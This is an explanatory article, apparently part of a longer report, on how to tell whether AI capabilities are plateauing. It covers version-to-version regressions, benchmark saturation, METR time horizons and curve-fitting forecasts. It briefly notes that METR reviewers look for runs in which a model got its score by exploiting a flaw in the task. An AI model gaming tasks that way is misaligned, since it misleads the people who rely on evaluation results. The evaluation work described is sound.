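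Results on the other tasks were mixed. GPT-4's share of helpful replies to sensitive questions fell to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. Both models did slightly better on visual puzzles. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence the models had lost capabilities, but that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit them. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

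A company that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program still had a broken product in June. The problem was easy to fix because GPT-4 had not lost the ability, but the company first had to notice it.

### Losses that averages hide

Two studies from 2026 tracked individual answers from one model version to the next. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models the same prompts, which asked them to grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query. The researchers counted a loss whenever the older version matched the human grade and the newer one didn't.

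Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 on both sets of queries, scoring 54.1% against 46.8% on one and 62.0% against 58.8% on the other, but 5.7% of the judgements went from right to wrong. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% of the judgements went from right to wrong, and accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on both sets.

The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but that doesn't fit its accuracy figures. GPT-4o Mini was right at most 60.3% of the time, so losing 28% of those judgements would have lowered accuracy by no more than 17 points. The figure must be a share of *all* judgements, which means that GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the judgements GPT-4o Mini had got right.

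The size of the loss also depended on the prompt. Yu and colleagues tried a second prompt that made the models check each passage against a fixed list of questions before grading it. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini beat GPT-4o Mini on both sets, and the loss was 11.5%. Much of the collapse was therefore a mismatch between the new model and the old prompt. The researchers also used another AI model to classify the losses, but only for the Gemini Flash family. Under the first prompt, formatting errors accounted for only 4.6% of that family's losses, while in 31.3% the newer model fixated on a single keyword or detail. These shares are rough because an AI model did the classification and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

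In a check for random variation, the Gemini Flash models' average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across three runs on one set of queries. But averages can stay steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so some of the smallest losses, such as the 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, could still be partly noise.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers six updates to small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points with each update. But on a set of 164 programming problems, the newer model in each of the five main updates failed 10 to 17 that the older model had solved.

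Some of the losses were on easy questions. One asked for the weekly income of a teacher with 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, where each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 gave the right answer, $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the result of counting one weekday instead of five. (The researchers had switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so this isn't the model at its best.)

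Sheng and Lu tried to predict such losses from the models' internal signals. A model's confidence in its answer worked well on multiple-choice questions when they already knew the old model had been right, but no signal worked on every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three trials they describe. For now, users have to test a new version on their own questions.

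### Comparing two versions

A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Give both versions the same questions, with the same answer key, prompts, tools, token limit and effort setting. Request each version by its exact name.
2. Run every question several times on each version.
3. Count the questions gained (the old version fails and the new one succeeds) and the questions lost (the reverse).
4. Calculate whether chance could explain the difference.
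5. Read the lost answers, and retry those questions with adjusted prompts to find the cause.

Suppose a company tests two versions on 500 questions and gets these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 325 | 25 |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 110 |

The old version got 350 right and the new one 365, a net gain of 15 questions, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 65 questions whose result changed. If the update made no overall difference, each of those would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. With $g$ questions gained and $l$ lost, the statistic is

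$$\frac{(g-l)^2}{g+l} = \frac{(40-25)^2}{65} \approx 3.46$$

Chance alone produces a value of 3.84 or more about 5% of the time. The result falls short of that conventional threshold, so the company can't confidently conclude that the new version is better overall. If the same net gain had come from 16 questions gained and 1 lost, the statistic would have been 13.2, very strong evidence of improvement.

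McNemar's test measures the net change, so it can't establish whether the 25 losses are real. With 40 gains and 40 losses, the statistic would be zero even if every loss were real. The 25 losses could also all be noise. If, for each of 100 of the 500 questions, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, two runs of the same model will show about 25 losses and 25 gains.

Repeated runs help to distinguish real losses from chance. If both versions have an even chance of answering a question correctly, the old one will succeed in all five runs and the new one will fail in all five only once in 1,024 cases. A question that shows this pattern is probably a real loss. Repeats make each question's result more precise, but five runs of 500 questions still count as 500 questions in McNemar's test. Treating them as 2,500 would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

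Running each question more times also narrows the uncertainty in an average score. When Artificial Analysis increased the runs per question from 10 to 25 on a test with long documents, and corrected some of the grading, the average margin of error fell from 4.7 points to 2.6.

If all 25 losses are real, the new version fails on 7% of the questions the old one answered correctly. Its gains may outweigh those losses for someone whose work covers a similar mix of topics to the test. But if 20 of the losses are among 30 questions about tax law, an accountant would be better off with the old version for as long as it is available.

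## Checking whether the models or the tests have stopped improving

If two versions of a model both answer every tax question correctly, an accountant comparing them can't tell from the scores which is better at tax. Record scores at the frontier can flatten for the same reason, so when they do, the first thing to check is whether the test can still measure an improvement. If it can't, the flat score is no evidence that the models have stalled.

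### How a test runs out

Suppose a laboratory gives a 500-question test to a series of models, and each model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. At first, one model can improve on the last by hundreds of questions. Once a model answers 95% correctly, the next can improve on it by at most 25.

The answer key may be wrong for some of those 25 questions. Models keep "failing" such questions however good they get, so they make up a growing share of the failures. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models failed most often had checks that rejected working solutions.

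Leaked test questions also narrow the gap between models' scores. A model that saw a question and its answer in training can answer correctly without having the ability being tested, so a more capable successor gains nothing on that question.

Say that 20% of the questions have leaked, that models repeat the listed answers to those, and that the key is wrong for 5% of the rest. A perfect model would then score 96%, and the series would look like this:

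| True error rate | Score on the test | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65.6% | – |
| 20% | 80.8% | 15.2 |
| 10% | 88.4% | 7.6 |
| 5% | 92.2% | 3.8 |
| 2.5% | 94.1% | 1.9 |

The last gain in the table is too small to distinguish from chance. On 500 questions, two equally good models that score around 92% will differ by more than 2 points about a quarter of the time. The newest model makes half as many real mistakes as the one before, but detecting the gain would take roughly 1,400 questions.

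### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text-only tests, many of which developers cite in their release reports. They call a test saturated if the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart *and* are near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the test has *stagnated*. The cause may be a limit of the models, a fault in the test or noise. A new kind of model may separate the scores again.

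Their index uses the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ on a test with $n$ questions:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

$R$ measures the gap between the leaders relative to the expected noise. When the gap is small compared with the noise, $S$ is close to 1. The usual noise formula divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{n}$ to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results.

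With that choice, if the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on 400 questions, the index is 0.84, which counts as high saturation. The usual formula would give 0.03, which counts as low.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 tests. When they switched to the usual formula, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, though the ranking of the tests changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated tests. The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best model's score as the ceiling. Telling them apart still requires finding out how high a perfect model could score.

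A test's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but a difference that small could be chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index assumes less noise when a test has more questions. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did keeping the questions secret, though only four tests did so. The 40 tests with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the faults may not be the reason.

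A second test can show whether the leading models are equal. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared published scores for 34 models and found that the five best at coding were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same five were 9.1 points apart. The models clearly differ in some ability, but they may still be equal at coding, which GPQA doesn't measure. A harder coding test would be a better check.

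### Reading the answers instead of the scores

Writing harder tests is slow and expensive, so researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tried to get more information from existing ones in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). Two models may solve the same problem, but one goes straight to the answer while the other makes false starts. The researchers asked whether such differences predict which model will do better on harder problems.

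They simulated saturation with past models. For each half-year, the saturated test was the set of questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They collected the new models' correct solutions to these questions, including the written reasoning and any tool use. They then tried to predict from these solutions alone how the new models would do on the harder questions.

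The best method was to have another AI model compare solutions in pairs and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a simple baseline. Scoring each solution separately, or using features such as its length, did not clearly beat the baseline.

The baseline was easy to beat, though. It predicted that every new model would match the average model of the previous half-year, so part of the 5.3-fold improvement may come just from accounting for newer models being better. The method also works best with the full written reasoning, which companies that sell closed models often withhold. In coding, cybersecurity and science, hiding the reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error.

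Judges from late 2024 underestimated the reasoning models released in early 2025. This is the worst failure, and the one that matters most for spotting a plateau, because someone who relied on those judges would have missed much of the progress that reasoning models brought.

### Joining easy and hard tests on one scale

When a test runs out and a harder one replaces it, someone has to compare an old model's 90% on the easy test with a new model's 60% on the hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this through models that took both. Its formula can be rearranged as

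$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha\,(C - D)$$

where $s$ is the expected score, $C$ the model's capability, and $D$ and $\alpha$ the test's difficulty and slope. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and three models get these scores:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | – |
| Model Y | 90% | 20% |
| Model Z | – | 60% |

Y's score on the easy test puts it 22 index points above X, and Z's score on the hard test puts it 18 points above Y. Z is therefore about 40 points above X, although the two never took the same test.

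The example also shows how saturation shrinks score gains. A new model 10 points better than Z would score 80% on the hard test, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the easy test it would score 99.3%, a gain of only 1.1 percentage points over Z's 98.2%.

The link is only as reliable as the scores of the models that provide it. If half of Y's correct answers on the hard test came from leaked questions, its score without the leak would be about 10%, and Z would be 26 points above Y instead of 18. Using many linking models reduces the effect of any one inaccurate score.

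Epoch AI estimates that scores on its index have risen by about 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. It found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Much of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, so progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

These rates determine how soon anyone can recognise a plateau. If each score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide and the errors are independent, two scores have to differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A gap that size takes six months to appear at 14 points a year and fourteen months at 6 points a year.

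GPT-4's eleven-month lead is therefore weaker evidence of a stall than it looks. At the slower rate, the best score should have risen by about 5.5 points in that time, too little to detect reliably from a single pair of scores. The record then rose by 16 points in ten months, so the index as it exists today had plenty of room above GPT-4, and the flat stretch reflected the models available rather than saturation. Nobody could have checked this at the time, because Epoch AI didn't publish the index until 2025.

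### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon comes from a similar curve, with the length of a task in place of the difficulty of a test. For each model, METR fits

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = a - b\log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person $t$ minutes. A better model has a higher $a$, and $b$ measures how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{a/b}$ minutes.

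Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks. The left side of the equation is +1.39 for the short tasks and −1.39 for the long ones. Four doublings separate 15 minutes from 4 hours, so $b$ is about 0.69. The curve crosses 50% after two of those doublings, so the model's time horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is 15 minutes.

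The real fit uses far more data. The version METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, each with about four human attempts. The recorded time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a recorded time of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the task.

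METR put GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### When METR's own test ran out

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and found the same doubling time, 196 days, although it reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

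The models soon caught up with the larger set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates become this imprecise when a model solves nearly all the tasks, because few failures are left for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the old chart, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart stopped there because METR had run out of long tasks, though a reader might have suspected a plateau.

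METR then wrote longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months over those 20 months. That is close to the reported rate, even though the new tasks are different.

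### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update also included tasks that a program can't easily score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

Models are improving at such work too. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests that models produce at least some useful designs, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so a plateau in judgement could go unnoticed for longer than one in coding.

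Epoch AI also tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. From Epoch AI's index, Naam estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon is 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on benchmarks and internal work, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

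Part of that gap arises because the 26.7-hour estimate is probably too high, even for benchmark tasks. The 27 hours METR measured two months later is a *50%* horizon, and the 80% horizon is normally much shorter. Impossible tasks also lower an 80% horizon. If nobody can do 15% of the jobs that employees assign, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a gap of 30-fold or more is too large to dismiss.

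However, performance at work can be low without having plateaued. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon still grew between June and October, though much more slowly than forecasts implied.

### Do the modelling choices create the trend?

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it is often based on a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

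If every human time is too low by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

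Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned whether difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range, it was close to METR's straight line. The new version also predicted results better on tasks they had left out of the fit.

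Some of the growth in time horizons while models were passing through that range therefore doesn't reflect improvement in the models. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was in that range. Today's best models are far beyond it, so this effect can't explain their recent gains. Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

A more basic objection is that every measure described here, including time horizons, may show which of two models is better but not *how much* better, just as finishing positions in a race don't show the runners' speeds.

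This objection undermines claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down. It weakens claims of a plateau much less, because those depend only on how the models rank. If no new model beats the old record on a test that could detect an improvement, the record is flat on any scale that keeps the same ranking.

### A checklist for flat scores

1. Have experts check the questions that all the leading models fail. If most of those questions are faulty, the test has run out, whatever the top score.
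2. Compare the gap between the old and new models with the margin of error. If the gain you would normally expect is smaller than that margin, use more questions or wait longer.
3. Write fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model does much worse on them, it had probably seen the old ones.
4. Give both models a harder test of the same skill. If the newer one clearly wins, the old test was saturated.
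5. Suspect the models if they still tie on sound, unseen questions that leave plenty of room for improvement, and the test has enough questions to detect the expected gain.

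## Judging a plateau from the trend line

While scores are still rising, the shape of the curve contains very little information about when they will level off, though forecasters usually look there for signs of a plateau. No exponential growth lasts forever, and people often conclude from this that AI progress must follow an S-shaped curve and will soon level off, but the premise doesn't imply that it will happen soon.

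### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic function. For a time horizon $h$ at date $t$, it is

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate, and $t_0$ the *inflection point*, the date at which the curve stops getting steeper and starts getting flatter. At that date the curve has reached half its ceiling. Long before it, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so dropping the 1 makes almost no difference:

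$$h(t) \approx K e^{r(t-t_0)}$$

This is ordinary exponential growth. If $E$ stands for its value, the logistic curve is exactly $E/(1+E/K)$. Here are an exponential that starts at one hour and two logistic curves that begin in the same way:

| Doublings | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
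| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three doublings, the two logistic curves are 7% apart, although one ceiling is ten times the other. No time horizon estimate is nearly that precise, so METR distrusts ceilings fitted to the early part of a curve.

The growth rate gives little extra warning of a plateau. On a logistic curve it is $r(1-h/K)$, so a horizon that initially doubles every 4 months would still be doubling every 4.3 months after the third row of the 100-hour column. The pace would slow to one doubling every 8 months only at the inflection point.

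### A plateau forecast from February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data for the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 19, 2025). METR had placed the inflection point of such a curve far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani dated it to June 6, 2025, eight months before they wrote the paper.

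They didn't state a ceiling, but it has to be twice the curve's height on that date. GPT-5 came out 62 days later with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the curve's typical error was only about 5 minutes. The curve must have been lower in June than in August, so the ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours. A second model narrows it down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 102 days before the inflection with a horizon of about 50 minutes. If the curve passes through both models, then in minutes

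$$K = 137\,(1+e^{-62r}) = 50\,(1+e^{102r})$$

which gives $r \approx 0.011$ per day and a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

METR had already published a higher figure on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of about five hours. That estimate's uncertainty ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so it didn't refute the ceiling by itself. Opus 4.6 followed on February 20, eleven days after the preprint, at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above 4.6 hours. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in January, so the scales don't match perfectly, but the new tasks would have to explain a more than threefold gap. By November the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, about eight times the implied ceiling.

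The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. Predicting twice GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes adds 16 to the total squared error, while predicting twice GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds 18,769. The last few models therefore almost entirely determined the fit, and over a single year even an exponential looks fairly straight. METR fits the *logarithm* of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts the same for every model.

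The logistic curve also had an advantage in fitting past data. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so if both are fitted in the same way, the logistic curve can never fit worse. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its curve to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair. The rule that the ceiling is twice the height at the inflection is also specific to the logistic curve. A Gompertz curve, another common S-shape, levels off at 2.7 times that height.

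### A second wave of growth

The paper's second model has an economic story behind it. It treats a time horizon as the product of a model's base ability and a boost from reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are separate logistic curves, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their sizes, and the boost is zero for models that don't reason. The fit put the inflection in base ability at November 21, 2024, and the one in reasoning at June 6, 2026. On this account, base models were flattening just as reasoning models arrived, and the gains from reasoning hid the slowdown.

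The model tracks METR's forecast until about July 3, 2026, and then falls below it. A very rough estimate of the model's ceiling starts from METR's seven-month doubling time, which, continued from GPT-5, gives a horizon of about 6 hours in June 2026. With base ability nearly flat and reasoning halfway through its growth, the horizon could at most double from there, to about 12 hours. METR had already measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 four months before the supposed inflection, and the 27 hours reported in November is more than twice that. The 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues is an average over many releases, so a slowdown since the summer is still possible, but AI systems have already passed the model's estimated ceiling.

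Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of $k$ logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections. Before the first inflection, all $k$ curves are growing, and the product grows like $e^{kx}$. Each curve that flattens lowers the growth rate by one unit, and growth stops after the last one flattens. Progress can stay exponential only if new technologies keep adding curves. The authors acknowledge that this follows from their assumption that every technology levels off. The theorem doesn't predict how many curves there will be, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

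They called continued exponential growth plausible, said they were not making a rigorous forecast, and said they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. The later models refute the ceilings, but not the criticism of existing forecasts. A version for the ICML machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they repeat the disclaimer and ask for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

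### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

A curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so it is better to test it on data left out of the fit. Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026 on four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the early part of the series, measured how far each one missed the scores of the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

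Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an upward bend in METR's series means growth faster than exponential. Epoch AI found an upward bend in that series, in its own index and in the mathematics index. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

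Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of improvement hard to detect.

The study tested for acceleration and could easily have missed a plateau, because none of its eight curves was S-shaped. Only the two made from separate straight lines could have bent downwards, while the other six had to grow at a constant or increasing rate. The winning pair of lines also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

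More recently, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are also advancing faster, at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

When one analysis included a curve with a ceiling, the data couldn't rule it out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2: a straight line in ability (exponential growth in the horizon), two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The straight line was projected to reach month-long tasks in September 2028 and the fastest curve in November 2027, while the levelling curve almost never reached them. A METR researcher objected that older models,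 back to 2019, would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating one. After those models were added, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

### Lindy's law

A trend's age might indicate when it will end, even if its curve can't. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes *Lindy's law* as the default for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend. Under this rule, the trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has.

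The arithmetic assumes that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's total life. If the trend is $s$ years old, it will last at least $t$ more years only if today falls within the first $s/(s+t)$ of its life, so

$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{s}{s+t}$$

Alexander dates the rapid scaling of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The median is seven more years. (The average is infinite, because very long lives remain fairly likely under this formula.)

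Alexander supports the rule with three examples of people who saw a bend in a trend too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installation would stop accelerating, but it didn't. The third example is the curve fitted by Ge and colleagues.

These failures are hand-picked, and failures of the opposite kind are easy to find. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population that became infinite on November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. Short-run forecasts of AI have also missed in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.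 METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast, although it comes from different and harder tasks.

The 22% also depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, which would lower it to 18%. But Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which was the arrival of reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's evidence. The first, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Counting from then to December 2026 makes the trend 2.25 years old, with a 47% chance of changing again within two years. That change could be an acceleration, since the formula predicts only how long a trend keeps its shape, not what replaces it.

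Also, people ask about a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life, rather than at a random moment. If nobody asked during the first half of a trend's life, the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend would fall from seven years to 2.3.

A further assumption is that trends have *Pareto* lifetimes, for which the chance of surviving longer falls as a power of age:

$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \left(\frac{s}{s+t}\right)^a$$

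Lindy's law is the case $a = 1$. With $a = 2$ the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%, and with $a = \tfrac12$ it falls to 12%. Alexander admits to not knowing what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. One way to justify $a = 1$ is to assume that the trend has a constant but unknown risk of ending, and that every level of risk seemed equally plausible beforehand. Seven years of survival then make high risks unlikely, and the formula with $a = 1$ follows exactly. But the formula describes an observer's ignorance, and some trends clearly become more likely to end as they age. An epidemic that has lasted a long time is closer to its end because it has fewer people left to infect.

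Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than applying Lindy's law, and for AI some of the inputs are known. Lindy's law gives a median of seven more years for the trend. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that would require runs about 78,000 times larger than today's. Two more years would require runs 25 times larger, which is at least conceivable. Better algorithms or a new method could sustain the trend after compute growth slows. But since compute is the main input and is likely to run short, someone who predicts seven more years has to argue for that and can't rely on the trend's age alone.

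Alexander argues that people who expect AI to stop short of some worrying level should either present a model of what drives progress or accept the Lindy default. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to people who expect the trend to continue. Even Alexander's 22% is too high for a planner to ignore.

### How much data it takes to detect a change

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. In their model, progress comes as separate improvements, or "ideas", which arrive at random intervals and each multiply capability by the same factor. Under steady progress the average interval stays constant. Under accelerating progress, each idea multiplies the arrival rate by $e^{\ell}$. The observer sees every idea from the start, knows the initial rate and $\ell$, and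 makes one decision after $n$ ideas. To keep the risk of error at 5% in either direction when $\ell$ is small, the observer needs about

$$n \approx 3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

ideas. The evidence builds up quickly, in proportion to $\ell^2 n^3$, because the two rates move further apart with every idea. An acceleration one eighth as strong needs only four times as many ideas.

In one example from Li and colleagues, each idea doubles capability and raises the arrival rate by 31%, so $\ell$ is about 0.27. The formula gives 7.6 ideas, and they work through the case of nine. By the ninth idea, the expected time left before the model's runaway growth is 9% of what it was at the start.

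Real observers are worse off. Li and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that observers who don't know the initial rate need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of ideas is enough. Observers of AI also see model releases and test scores, and have to guess which reflect a new idea.

Li and colleagues proved their result only for acceleration, but to a first approximation, detecting a slowdown takes the same number of ideas. If each idea *divides* the arrival rate by $e^{\ell}$, the leading term in the evidence still depends on $\ell^2$, so it is the same whether the rate rises or falls. However, the ideas take much longer to arrive in a slowdown. With $\ell = 0.27$ and an initial average of four months between ideas, nine ideas take about 15 months if progress is accelerating, three years if steady, and 11 years if slowing.

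An observer needn't wait for the ninth idea to detect a slowdown, though, because a long gap is itself evidence. If ideas arrive at random but at a constant average rate, a given gap has only a 5% chance of lasting more than three times the average. For doublings of the time horizon that arrive every 3.6 months on average, that threshold is about 11 months. But someone who checks every gap risks a false alarm, because even when the rate hasn't changed, there is a 37% chance that at least one of nine gaps will be that long. A sudden stop therefore shows up within a year or so, while a gradual slowdown can take much longer to confirm.

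Measurement error adds to the delay. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months and then slows to doubling every eight. After $m$ months, the horizon is $m/8$ doublings below the old trend. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, or about 2.5 doublings above it. With estimates that imprecise, a single new model would fall clearly below the old trend only after about 20 months. Longer tasks and more models would shorten the delay.

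Even a clear bend in time horizons might come from measuring task difficulty in human time. Fithian and Nguyen point out that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI may not stay steady on tasks longer than those in METR's current data. If difficulty rises steeply beyond some length, the time horizon will flatten even though the models are improving as fast as before. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly from which tasks it solves. If that estimate keeps rising at the old pace while the time horizon levels off, the bend comes from converting difficulty to human time.

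## Finding out whether pre-training has stopped paying

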